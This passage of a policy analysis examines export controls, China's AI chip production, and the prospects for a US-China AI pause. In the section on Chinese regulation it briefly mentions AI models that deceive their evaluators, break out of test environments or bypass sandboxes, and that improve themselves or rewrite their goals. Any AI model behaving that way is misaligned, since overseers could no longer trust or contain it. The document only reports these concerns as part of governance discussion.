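| Europe, satellites without US parts | 1999 | An established satellite industry | By 2007 | Comparable, though some still had US parts |
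| China, supercomputer processors | 2015 | Chinese processors in use by 2011 | 2016 and 2018 | World's fastest computer for two years |
| Soviet Union, computers | From 1949 | Its own designs from about 1950 | Copies of IBM machines from 1972 | About a decade behind by the late 1980s |
| Libya, nuclear weapons | From the 1970s | Almost none | None | Gave up in 2003 |

### Cases cited for the claim

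British scientists helped to build the first atomic bombs. In August 1946 the US Congress passed the McMahon Act, which barred the government from sharing nuclear information even with allies, and in January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to make a bomb. British government historians write in *What's the Context?* (2022) that this decision formalised what many people had assumed since August 1945. Ministers had approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, eight months before the act, although the popular version treats the decision to make a bomb as a response to it.

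The McMahon Act probably slowed Britain down, though nobody can say by how much. Britain tested a bomb in October 1952 and had only ten by 1955. It could proceed alone because its scientists had returned from the American project knowing how the weapon worked, and because its government was willing to pay for something it could not afford. The ministers in charge of spending were not at the 1947 meeting that approved the bomb. After Britain tested hydrogen bombs in 1957, the United States agreed to share nuclear technology again. Any other excluded state could have concluded that building the weapon was the way to regain access.

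India's rocket engine is a weaker case for the claim. In 1991 its space agency agreed to buy cryogenic engines, which burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen, from the Soviet Union, along with the technology to make them. The United States objected that the technology could be used for missiles and imposed sanctions. In 1993 Russia agreed to supply engines without the technology. India started its own engine project in 1994. The first flight with an Indian engine failed in 2010, and a later flight succeeded in January 2014.

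India was already seeking independence before the denial, since under the original contract it would have learned to make the engines. The denial delayed that independence, perhaps by more than a decade, although a false spying case against engineers on the programme in 1994 may also have caused delay. India had help from Russia, which supplied seven complete engine stages. These kept the rocket flying from 2001, and the Indian engine closely followed the Russian design.

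American export controls on satellites show how denying technology can move business between countries. In 1999 an American law put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. The French-led company now called Thales Alenia Space responded with satellites it advertised as free of American parts, and a Chinese rocket launched one of them, Chinasat 6B, in 2007. American manufacturers' share of the world market fell from about 52% in 2000 to 30% in 2008.

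However, CSIS concludes that the effect of these satellites is "often overstated". European companies already made communications satellites, and the telecommunications slump after 2000 also changed the market. The new satellites were also not fully independent of American suppliers. Thales Alenia Space stopped offering them in 2013, after an investigation found that an American supplier had sold it restricted components. The United States eased its export rules the following year.

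In 2015, news broke that Washington had blocked Intel from selling processors to Chinese supercomputing centres, including the owners of Tianhe-2, who had planned to upgrade it with Intel chips. They designed a replacement chip, and the upgraded machine entered the rankings in 2018. The ban therefore delayed the upgrade by about three years and led China to develop another domestic chip. The ban is unlikely to have produced China's Sunway TaihuLight, which became the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2016, about fourteen months after the news broke. Engineers could hardly have designed its processor, manufactured 40,000 copies and built the machine in that time, and the processor belonged to a Chinese line that was already running a supercomputer in 2011.

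Denying China technology may also have made its computers harder to monitor. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Chinese announcements of new supercomputers frequently led to American restrictions, and in 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the international rankings. The effect was limited, since the number of Chinese systems the researchers could identify rose again in 2024. But a coalition that relies on public information to find chips should expect denial to reduce that information.

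### Cases cited against it

From 1949 to 1994, CoCom, the Western embargo committee, restricted sales of advanced computers to communist countries. The Soviet Union could design good machines. Its BESM-6, completed in 1967, performed about a million operations a second, though an American computer released three years earlier was already about three times as fast. At the end of the 1960s, the Soviet government chose to copy IBM's System/360 computers so that it could use their software. The first copies appeared in 1972, after IBM had begun selling the next generation. By the late 1980s, Western analysts commonly estimated that Soviet computing was about a decade behind.

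The Soviet Union had a large home market, plenty of state money and a known design to copy, yet it did not create a rival industry. The CoCom embargo probably contributed by making it hard to buy the equipment for mass-producing reliable chips. But historians also blame the planned economy, which gave factory managers little reason to improve their products, and the decision to copy, which meant each Soviet machine started years behind the original. The embargo also leaked. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary secretly sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. Since every communist economy was both planned and under embargo, nobody can cleanly separate the two effects.

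East Germany shows how expensive independence can be for a small state. It spent billions of marks on microelectronics before unveiling a one-megabit memory chip in 1988. Japanese companies were already mass-producing such chips, and East German factories never made many.

Libya wanted nuclear weapons from the 1970s but had few engineers and could not find a government that would sell it what it needed. It eventually bought centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. In 2003 American and allied agents intercepted a shipment of parts, and Libya gave up the programme two months later, when it was still far from building a bomb.

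India's civilian nuclear industry is a mixed case. Canada stopped helping India build reactors after its 1974 nuclear test, so India finished them on its own and built more to the Canadian design. It had planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000 but had less than 3,000. Denial slowed the industry, but it also left India able to build reactors without another country's permission.

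A comparison of many cases is less encouraging for a coalition. In a 2014 article in *International Security*, the nuclear expert R. Scott Kemp examined centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that most programmes had succeeded without much foreign help. But centrifuges are much easier to make than advanced chips. A small team of good engineers can build a centrifuge from ordinary industrial materials, while a chip factory needs hundreds of specialised machines that few companies can make.

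The famous cases are also a biased sample. People remember Britain's bomb and India's engine because those efforts succeeded, but overlook states that never tried or gave up early.

### What happened to Chinese firms

Economists can reduce this bias by comparing firms affected by a denial with similar firms that weren't. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 American rule that restricted sales to China of products with military uses. Officials dropped 18 of the 77 product categories on their draft list, so Chinese importers of those products serve as a comparison group.

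The affected firms' imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by 89.5%, and their total imports of these products fell by 55.4%, so imports from other countries replaced only part of the loss. The firms' research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products applied for 361% more patents in related fields.

That last figure represents a rise from a low base, from about 0.02 related patents per firm per year to about 0.09. Liu and colleagues also had to identify the suppliers from tax records that begin in 2014, so some may have won their customers because of the rule. When they match firms more closely, the rise in patents remains statistically significant but the rise in research spending does not. Patents are also a better measure of activity than of whether a firm can make what it used to import, and the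 affected firms' sales fell by 3.4%.

*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found the opposite effect on patents. It examined Chinese firms on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Listing reduced the number and quality of a firm's patents. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, and it was smaller for firms that already had many patents.

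The two results may be compatible, because the 2007 rule took away products, while listing also broke up research partnerships. Both teams found more patenting among firms whose technologies feed into the restricted ones, though the increase was modest in Cao and colleagues' data. If that pattern is general, denying technology weakens the targeted firms and strengthens their domestic suppliers.

Listing hurts the listed firms. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimate that it cuts revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, but does not, on average, put firms out of business. They work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They cannot tell from their data whether firms moved business into new, unlisted companies, so the actual losses may be smaller. They also cite several recent studies in which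 listed firms did more research, contrary to Cao and colleagues.

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that listed Chinese firms replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese ones, and that their existing suppliers in other countries earned more. The American suppliers together lost about $130 billion in market value and did not find new customers in the next three years. Chip-making members of a pause would have to accept such losses.

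The chip controls are recent, and the best evidence on them concerns trade. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a European Commission paper, examines four rounds of American controls between 2020 and 2023. American chip exports to China fell by 21%, while other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66%, worth about $11 billion a year. The European Union's rose by 139%. Some of this may be stockpiling ahead of further restrictions. Either way, China used the gap between American and allied rules to buy equipment for making its own chips.

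Evidence on investment is mixed. The Diplomat's *China Boosts Semiconductor Subsidies as US Tightens Restrictions* (2023) put China's chip subsidies at $150 billion or more in 2022, before the main controls could have had much effect. Beijing increased a tax credit for chip research in September 2023 and announced a $47.5 billion state fund in May 2024, the third in a decade according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. But ChinaTalk found that government and private investment in Chinese makers of chip equipment fell sharply in 2022, a year of pandemic lockdowns, and recovered only slightly in 2023. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls have since made China's efforts more unified and urgent. The controls most likely strengthened a policy China already had.

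### When denial produced a rival

The clearest common factor in the successes is that denial was partial. Britain still had its scientists' knowledge, and India received Russian engines. Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 drone relied for years on an Austrian-designed engine and a Canadian camera. Partial denial gives a state a reason to become independent while leaving it the means to do so.

The chip controls have had the same weakness. Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025), in *Silent Saboteurs*, describe how the United States withdrew its companies' engineers from China's advanced chip factories in 2022, while employees of Japanese and Dutch companies could stay unless they held American passports. Press reports gave Huawei six months' warning to stockpile high-bandwidth memory before Washington restricted it in December 2024.

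A pause led by both Washington and Beijing could deny technology more completely than either could alone. During the Cold War and since, a state that one great power refused could often turn to another. A state outside a joint pause would not have that option, provided the chip-making allies also refused to supply it.

Copying a known design helps most when the technology is stable. Britain, India and Pakistan copied technology that would still be useful ten years later, while Soviet engineers copied computers that were obsolete by the time they went on sale. A pause that also restricts chip research, as MIRI's draft does, would make it easier for excluded states to catch up because the best chips would stop improving. Suppose an excluded state is ten years behind the best chipmakers and makes one and a half years' worth of progress every year. It would need 20 years to catch up if the leaders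 kept advancing at their usual pace, but less than seven if they stopped.

The home market matters because a chip factory has to sell enough to cover its cost. A factory that costs $20 billion and is useful for five years needs to earn $4 billion a year to recover that cost, on top of what it spends on materials and staff. A state that buys $1 billion of chips a year would have to subsidise most of the cost or find customers abroad, and coalition members could agree not to buy. China and perhaps India or the European Union could support such a factory from domestic demand. The Gulf states could pay for one but would have few buyers at home.

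State money seems necessary for the most expensive projects, but it does not guarantee success, as the Soviet and East German cases show. Private firms accounted for most of the increase in innovation in Liu and colleagues' study, though the sample had too few state-owned firms for a reliable comparison. A government that gives its firms both money and a captive market may do better than one that relies on planning alone.

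### The dilemma for a pause

These conditions suggest that denial would keep most small and medium-sized states away from the frontier for a decade or more, but would be least reliable against the few large ones. A coalition that denies technology would therefore face fewer capable states now, but perhaps more later, with less power to stop them.

Suppose five states outside a pause could reach the frontier by buying chips. If the coalition refuses to sell, none of them can reach it for ten years, but each has a 20% chance of building its own chip industry within twenty. If the coalition sells them chips under inspection, that chance falls to 5%, because each state has less reason to try. The chance that at least one of the five builds its own industry is 67% if the coalition refuses to sell and 23% if it sells under inspection.

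The risk of selling is that any of the five might expel the inspectors and use its chips to reach the frontier. The coalition could then only stop further deliveries and wait for the chips to wear out. For a pause of a few years, refusing to sell looks safer on these invented numbers, since no excluded state would have time to build an industry. For a pause meant to last decades, selling under inspection looks better, if the inspections work. A coalition could also sell chips but not the machines to make them.

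A coalition that denies technology to a country loses information as well as influence. Japanese and Dutch companies told their governments that if the companies' engineers left Chinese factories, Chinese engineers would quickly replace them, and the companies would no longer see how the factories used their machines. The companies had an interest in staying, but inspectors of a pause would want the same information, and it would be harder to get in a country that no longer needed foreign suppliers.

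American controls since 2022 have slowed China, whose cooperation a pause most needs, but have also encouraged it to develop a separate supply of chips. If the two governments later agreed to a pause, the Netherlands and Taiwan would have less control over what China could build, and inspectors would depend more on access to Chinese factories. Without an agreement, China could sell chips to states that the United States had refused to supply.

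## China's own chip industry

How far a coalition could cut China off from AI chips depends on how many China can make without foreign parts. In 2026 it can make about 500,000 H100-equivalents this way, roughly 2% of what Nvidia will produce. That would not help China much in a race with the United States, but it is a lot for a country trying to get around a pause, since 500 H100-equivalents could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about three weeks.

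### American controls since 2022

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Banned sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, and of machines for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Tightened the limits and extended them to Chinese-owned companies in other countries |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory |
| April 2025 | Required licences for Nvidia's H20, which stopped sales; agreed in July to grant them |
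| January 2026 | Began to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricted the supply of chips to foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies |

The 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which a chip exchanges data with others, so a chip that stayed within either limit was still legal to sell. Nvidia designed the H800, a degraded H100, to comply with the rule, according to Allen's *Written Testimony* to a congressional committee. After the government tightened the limits in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20.

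The H200 is one of Nvidia's standard products and has more than six times the H20's processing power, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations. President Trump agreed to its sale to China in December 2025. The January rule caps exports to China at half the number of chips the seller ships to American customers, and the government collects a 25% tariff on them. House of Representatives records list approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May 2026, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records don't confirm any deliveries.

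Few of the chips arrived, mostly because the Chinese government would not let them in. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, and several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

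The November rule on rented computing power applies to data centres that give Chinese companies the equivalent of more than about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Commerce Department claims that the 2023 rule already covered such rentals. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this claim, because companies had reasonably concluded that renting was legal.

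### How much Huawei produces

Huawei designs the Ascend chips, which provide about 80% of the AI computing power that China produces. Estimates of its output vary widely.

| Year | Ascend chips | Nvidia chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 200,000 to 800,000 | 4.5 million | About 1% to 5% |
| 2026 | 1 to 2 million | 5.9 to 6.75 million | About 2% to 6% |
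| 2027 | 2 to 4 million | 10 million | 1% to 2% |
| 2028 | | | About 1%, using only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory |

The lowest estimate for 2025 comes from the US Commerce Department and the highest from Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, thought Huawei could make millions that year. The estimates differ partly because Huawei had stockpiled foreign parts, and outsiders can't tell how fast it used them. McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend processors in 2023 and 2024, in breach of American export controls. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* raises the possibility that these processors went into most of the Ascends sold so far, which would mean China's own factories are weaker than the totals suggest.

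Estimates of Huawei's output have risen. In December 2025 McGuire used 800,000 chips as a deliberately high assumption for that year, and Epoch AI now uses the same number as its central estimate. His conclusion still holds because Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. In 2026 Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with about 15% of the computing power. On Epoch AI's figures, that comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, would bring China's total to about 1.1 million, or 5% of Nvidia's. Google and other American companies also make AI chips, so the gap between China and the United States is wider than this.

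The Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip for 2026, has about half the processing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei has moved the launch of the 950's successor, the 960, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. If the 960 doubles the 950's performance, as Huawei promises, it will roughly match the H100 on paper. McGuire and Epoch AI both estimate that Nvidia's best chip will by then be about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's.

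Huawei's chips probably perform worse in use than their specifications suggest, because its software is less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with Huawei engineers on site, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia. It now plans to install at least 160,000 of the faster version of the Ascend 950 in Inner Mongolia to run its models. That is half the number of those chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. Chinese developers still rely mostly on Nvidia for training, which a pause would limit.

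Huawei's chairman Eric Xu says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to the Vietnamese news report *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* (Kiến Thức). He gave no sales figures. The claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence of the industry's size, since the US and Chinese governments have kept most Nvidia chips out of the country.

### Factories and memory

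SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes the processors. Without EUV machines, it has to print each fine layer in several passes on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which is slower and spoils more chips. Its best process fits half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the 5-nanometre class this decade. TSMC began mass production at that level in 2020.

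Yield, the share of finished chips that work, matters as much as density. If defects occur at random, the yield is e^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the area of the chip. In Epoch AI's illustration, 70% of phone processors measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect rate, the yield would be 35% for a 400-square-millimetre piece of silicon and 18% for a 665-square-millimetre piece. The 2025 Ascend chip used two pieces of about 665 square millimetres, and the Ascend 950 uses two of about 400. Huawei therefore probably gave up computing power per chip to get more working chips.

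Few yield figures are published, and those are hard to check. A secondary account, *How Far Behind Is China in the AI Race?*, reports that Huawei's yield rose from 20% to 40% by early 2025 and that its target is 60%. It puts SMIC's capacity at about 50,000 silicon wafers a month.

High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit for now. Before the December 2024 controls, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory, which Epoch AI expects them to use up in 2026. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is only starting to replace it. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for this memory at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month in 2028.

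Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects this year, about 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and 750,000 use a slower type of memory that CXMT can supply. Each chip is equivalent to half an H100, so the last two groups make up the 500,000 H100-equivalents that China could produce without foreign memory.

According to Epoch AI, Chinese memory alone will not close Huawei's gap with Nvidia in computing power. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a combined gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 the memory gap falls to 11 times, but Nvidia gets nine times as much computing power per gigabyte, so the combined gap is still about 100 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much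 memory as China could supply in 2028, it would produce only 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

Huawei's absolute output could still become large. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, between half and four-fifths of what Nvidia will make in 2026. A coalition formed in 2030 could therefore face an independent producer of that size.

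### Chipmaking machines

China's chip factories still depend heavily on imported machines. Chinese toolmakers have about 28% of the domestic market in 2026, and the investment research firm Bernstein expects them to have 52% by 2028, according to Soha's Vietnamese news report *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*.

In July 2026 a Shanghai company began producing immersion DUV machines, the most advanced kind that SMIC uses, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). It planned to deliver the first to major chipmakers within the year. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes this as a move towards limited commercial use. If the machines work reliably, China could replace some of the Dutch equipment in its present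 factories, but it would not gain a more advanced process.

That would take EUV machines, which ASML has never sold to China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype early that year (republished in Daily Sabah as *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*, 2025). Former ASML engineers had copied the company's design, using some components from older machines bought second-hand. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. Its main weakness was its optics, because China could not get mirrors like those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

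The government's goal was to make working chips on the prototype by 2028. People close to the project considered 2030 more realistic, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030. Mass production would come later than the first working chips. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and customers did not sell chips made on its EUV machines until 2019. China can copy an existing machine, so it might take half as long, but that would still mean about 2034.

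News from 2026 fits the later dates better. In the autumn, a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source with an output of about 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's customers were already using 250-watt sources in mass production in 2018. Langdao expects to need three to five years before it can sell its source, which is only one part of an EUV machine. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reaches a similar judgment about China's EUV effort as a whole.

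### Did the controls work?

McGuire thinks the controls are working and that the government should keep them. Huawei's output was small relative to Nvidia's in 2025, and he expects the ratio to shrink. He calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia. He disputes that Huawei is a rising competitor because its own plans showed that its 2026 chip would be weaker than its 2025 one. Epoch AI largely agrees, finding that controls have made Huawei's progress "far harder, slower, and more expensive" without stopping it.

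The opposing view comes mainly from companies with an interest in selling to China, though that doesn't make it wrong. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%, and the controls had given Chinese rivals the motivation and state support to advance faster. Peter Wennink warned while he was head of ASML that the controls would force China to develop the most advanced machines itself. Techzine's *How close is China’s EUV project to eliminating ASML’s monopoly?* treats the Shenzhen prototype as a sign that he was right.

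The two sides mostly address different questions. McGuire measures how much computing power China produces, while Huang and Wennink were worried about whether China would keep needing foreign suppliers. Reuters' sources on the Shenzhen project provide evidence for both sides. They said that export restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and constrained Huawei's output of advanced chips, and one of them said that China wants the United States "100% kicked out of its supply chains".

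The timing only partly supports Wennink. China began its drive to recruit foreign chip experts in 2019, a year after Washington started pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales and three years before the main chip controls. So the early pressure may have prompted the project, but the 2022 controls did not. China's state funds for the chip industry predate both.

Events in 2026 complicated both sides' arguments. McGuire considered China's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Washington then approved the much better H200, and Beijing held most of those back too. Beijing may have been holding out for even better chips, but it is at least as plausible that it was protecting Huawei's market. The refusal also weakens Huang's case for selling more, because even if American controls helped create China's chip industry, relaxing them no longer seems enough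 to stop it.

### What a second supply chain does to a pause

If China stayed outside a pause, a coalition could deny it chips, memory, chipmaking machines and repairs. This would hurt as long as China still buys most of its chipmaking equipment abroad. But SMIC could keep using the machines it has, and Chinese toolmakers would replace more of them each year. The coalition could slow but not stop the growth of China's computing power, and China's 2026 output of 500,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for many forbidden training runs.

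China could also supply other states that the coalition had cut off. Xu says that Huawei has no plans for large-scale AI chip exports because it cannot meet demand at home, though it might supply limited numbers to countries with an urgent need. Huawei has explored sales to Malaysia and Egypt. A shortage would limit commercial exports, but very few exports would be enough to make a pause fail. If China exported 5% of the million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2028, the buyers could together reach MIRI's limit in less than six hours.

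Without a Chinese supply chain, the cooperation of any one of Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan might eventually be enough to halt production. Once China can make everything itself, a halt also requires China's consent. If China is 50% likely to consent, the chance of a complete halt is about 50%, even if all four of the others cooperate.

If China joins the pause, its chip industry is much less of a problem. SMIC and a few memory makers produce nearly all of China's advanced AI chips, so inspectors would need to watch only a handful of factories, as they would elsewhere. Beijing's handling of the H200 suggests that it can control what its largest companies buy, but the large number of smuggled chips in China suggests that it controls smaller buyers less well, or has not tried to. Third states would still depend on foreign suppliers, and the pause would cover both the Chinese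 and the non-Chinese ones.

Independence would also make China harder to punish. As long as its factories need Dutch machines and Korean memory, other members can respond to a breach by cutting off supplies. Without that option, they would have to rely on broader sanctions or on restarting their own AI development. The threat to restart is not always credible in Gan's model.

The Shenzhen laboratory also suggests that inspectors could miss secret chip work. Engineers there worked under false names, and Huawei kept the teams on its chip projects isolated from one another. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor, yet the press did not report it for most of a year. A production line would be harder to hide because it needs far more workers, suppliers and electricity, and even the prototype leaked when people described it to Reuters. But a chip register based on China's declared factories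 would miss any chips made in an undeclared one.

These changes will happen gradually, since China will probably replace foreign memory and DUV machines before it can make its own EUV machines. If it can't do that until 2030 or later, the Netherlands could keep China from using the most advanced processes for several more years, but its power to halt Chinese chip production is already shrinking.

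## Whether China and the United States would both agree

As China's chip industry grows, a pause depends more on its consent. A common argument against any pause treats that consent as the whole question. It has three steps:

1. No state other than the United States and China could reach the frontier alone before a pause ended.
2. If the United States paused without China, China would take the lead.
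3. Beijing would refuse to join, or would join and cheat.

The argument that China decides whether a pause is possible depends on all three claims, and it also assumes that the United States is willing to pause. In late 2026, the US president was publicly refusing to slow down.

### Everyone else's share

A scientific panel set up by the United Nations estimates that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution commentary (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A single state with the remaining 10% or so would have two-thirds as much as China and might be a serious contender, but many states share it.

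The claim that nobody else could catch up in time therefore holds for a pause of a year or two, about as long as Scher and colleagues expect the next closest actor to need. It is doubtful for a pause of ten years, unless the coalition also controls chip sales. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. This policy could keep the rest of the world further behind.

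### How soon China would take the lead

In September Trump put the American lead over China at a year or a year and a half, and said some people put it at two years (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He gave this as a reason not to slow down, but a longer lead also makes it safer to pause alone. In Gan's baseline, a follower that is one year behind needs about two years to catch up after the leader stops. At that ratio, China would need two or three years to close the lead Trump estimated, and about fourteen months to close the seven-month lead that analysts usually estimate. Both catch-up times are probably too long, because China has more compute than Gan's baseline follower.

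China would need longer to overtake the United States than to catch up, but American companies could lose customers before either happened. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as trying to win over the rest of the world with open-source AI. That would be easier if American products stopped improving. The second step of the argument is therefore weak for a one-year pause and strong for one lasting several years.

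### What Chinese regulators have written

Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, lists dangers that American safety researchers also worry about: models that improve themselves, deceive the people evaluating them or break out of test environments. It asks developers to check safety during training, but it is only guidance. Poe Zhao, an analyst and founder of the publication Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that the framework gives no independent evaluator an enforceable right to monitor a model continuously during training.

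China's binding rules apply mainly to services. The Interim Measures for Generative AI Services cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Before launch, some of these companies must complete a security assessment and file with regulators. After launch, they must police content, protect users and label what their systems generate. Regulators can also inspect the training data and algorithms.

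A company that trained a powerful model and used it only in its own laboratory would probably fall outside these rules, because it would not be serving the public. A pause would have to cover such a company. Zhao notes a similar gap for open-weight models, since publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service.

The rules still give Chinese officials a legal power that the US federal government has not claimed. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 creates a scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the scheme is voluntary and that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. If a pause began now, Beijing would have more authority than Washington to check its own companies' compliance.

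Chinese regulators are also paying attention to systems that act on their own. On 1 September the cyberspace regulator called for vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes, the controlled environments meant to contain them. In July TC260 issued a guide to deploying AI agents safely, and on 18 September it began consulting on another about developing them. Neither guide is mandatory. China has no comprehensive AI law, although the government confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on one.

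### What Chinese leaders have said

Xi Jinping's public position is that people must stay in control of AI. He urged safeguards at the White House on 24 September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). When he met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Neither statement commits China to any limit on development, and a government could make both while developing AI as fast as it can.

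On 14 September, Reuters asked China's Foreign Ministry about American calls to slow AI development and about a claim by Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, that a Chinese lead would threaten US security. The spokesman replied that spreading threat narratives and engaging in vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. This is the closest China has come to an official answer on slowing down, but Zhao reads it as a response to Amodei's framing rather than a position on any particular way of slowing down.

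Other officials have complained mainly about exclusion:

- Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors on 13 November that the two countries should cooperate more on AI, and he opposed the tendency to turn technology into a security issue (VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026)).
- Three days later a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, answered that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should form closed circles around it, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.
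- An editorial in China Daily, a state newspaper, accused Washington on 12 November of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China.

China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it expects to host in Shanghai, and twenty-nine countries have signed the agreement to establish it. Xi wants the United Nations to lead on regulation.

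Nobody knows whether China would refuse a verified pause, because the United States has not offered one. The statements suggest that China would ask for access to chips in return and would object to a pause designed by a group of American allies.

### What Chinese scientists and companies want

Prominent Chinese scientists have been more direct than the government. At a forum in Hong Kong, several rejected American executives' calls to slow down, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which cites the South China Morning Post. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said, "Development is paramount." Gao sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, so his opinion may be closer to the government's than most academics' opinions are, but it is not policy.

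Gao would, however, accept restrictions on systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Supporters of a pause have similar worries and would disagree with him mainly about how near such systems are. The panel spent much of its time on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human help, and reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with it. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If he is right, a rule that applies only once a system has become dangerous could take effect too late.

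Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategy, argued that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful figures with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and wanted companies to be required to report incidents.

Chinese companies have financial reasons to keep developing AI. Zhipu and MiniMax are publicly traded, and Moonshot has reportedly moved towards a listing in Hong Kong. Investors who reward growth push them to release products faster. But Zhao adds that companies may postpone training when computing costs outrun their funds. A developer that could not afford its next training run would lose less from a pause than its American rivals would, though it might not welcome a pause that stopped it from ever catching up.

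### Whether Beijing would cheat

The evidence that China would cheat on a pause is indirect, because China has never signed a limit on AI development and so has no record of keeping or breaking one. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme despite a treaty it had helped to write, and the Shenzhen lithography laboratory shows that China can hide an important project for months.

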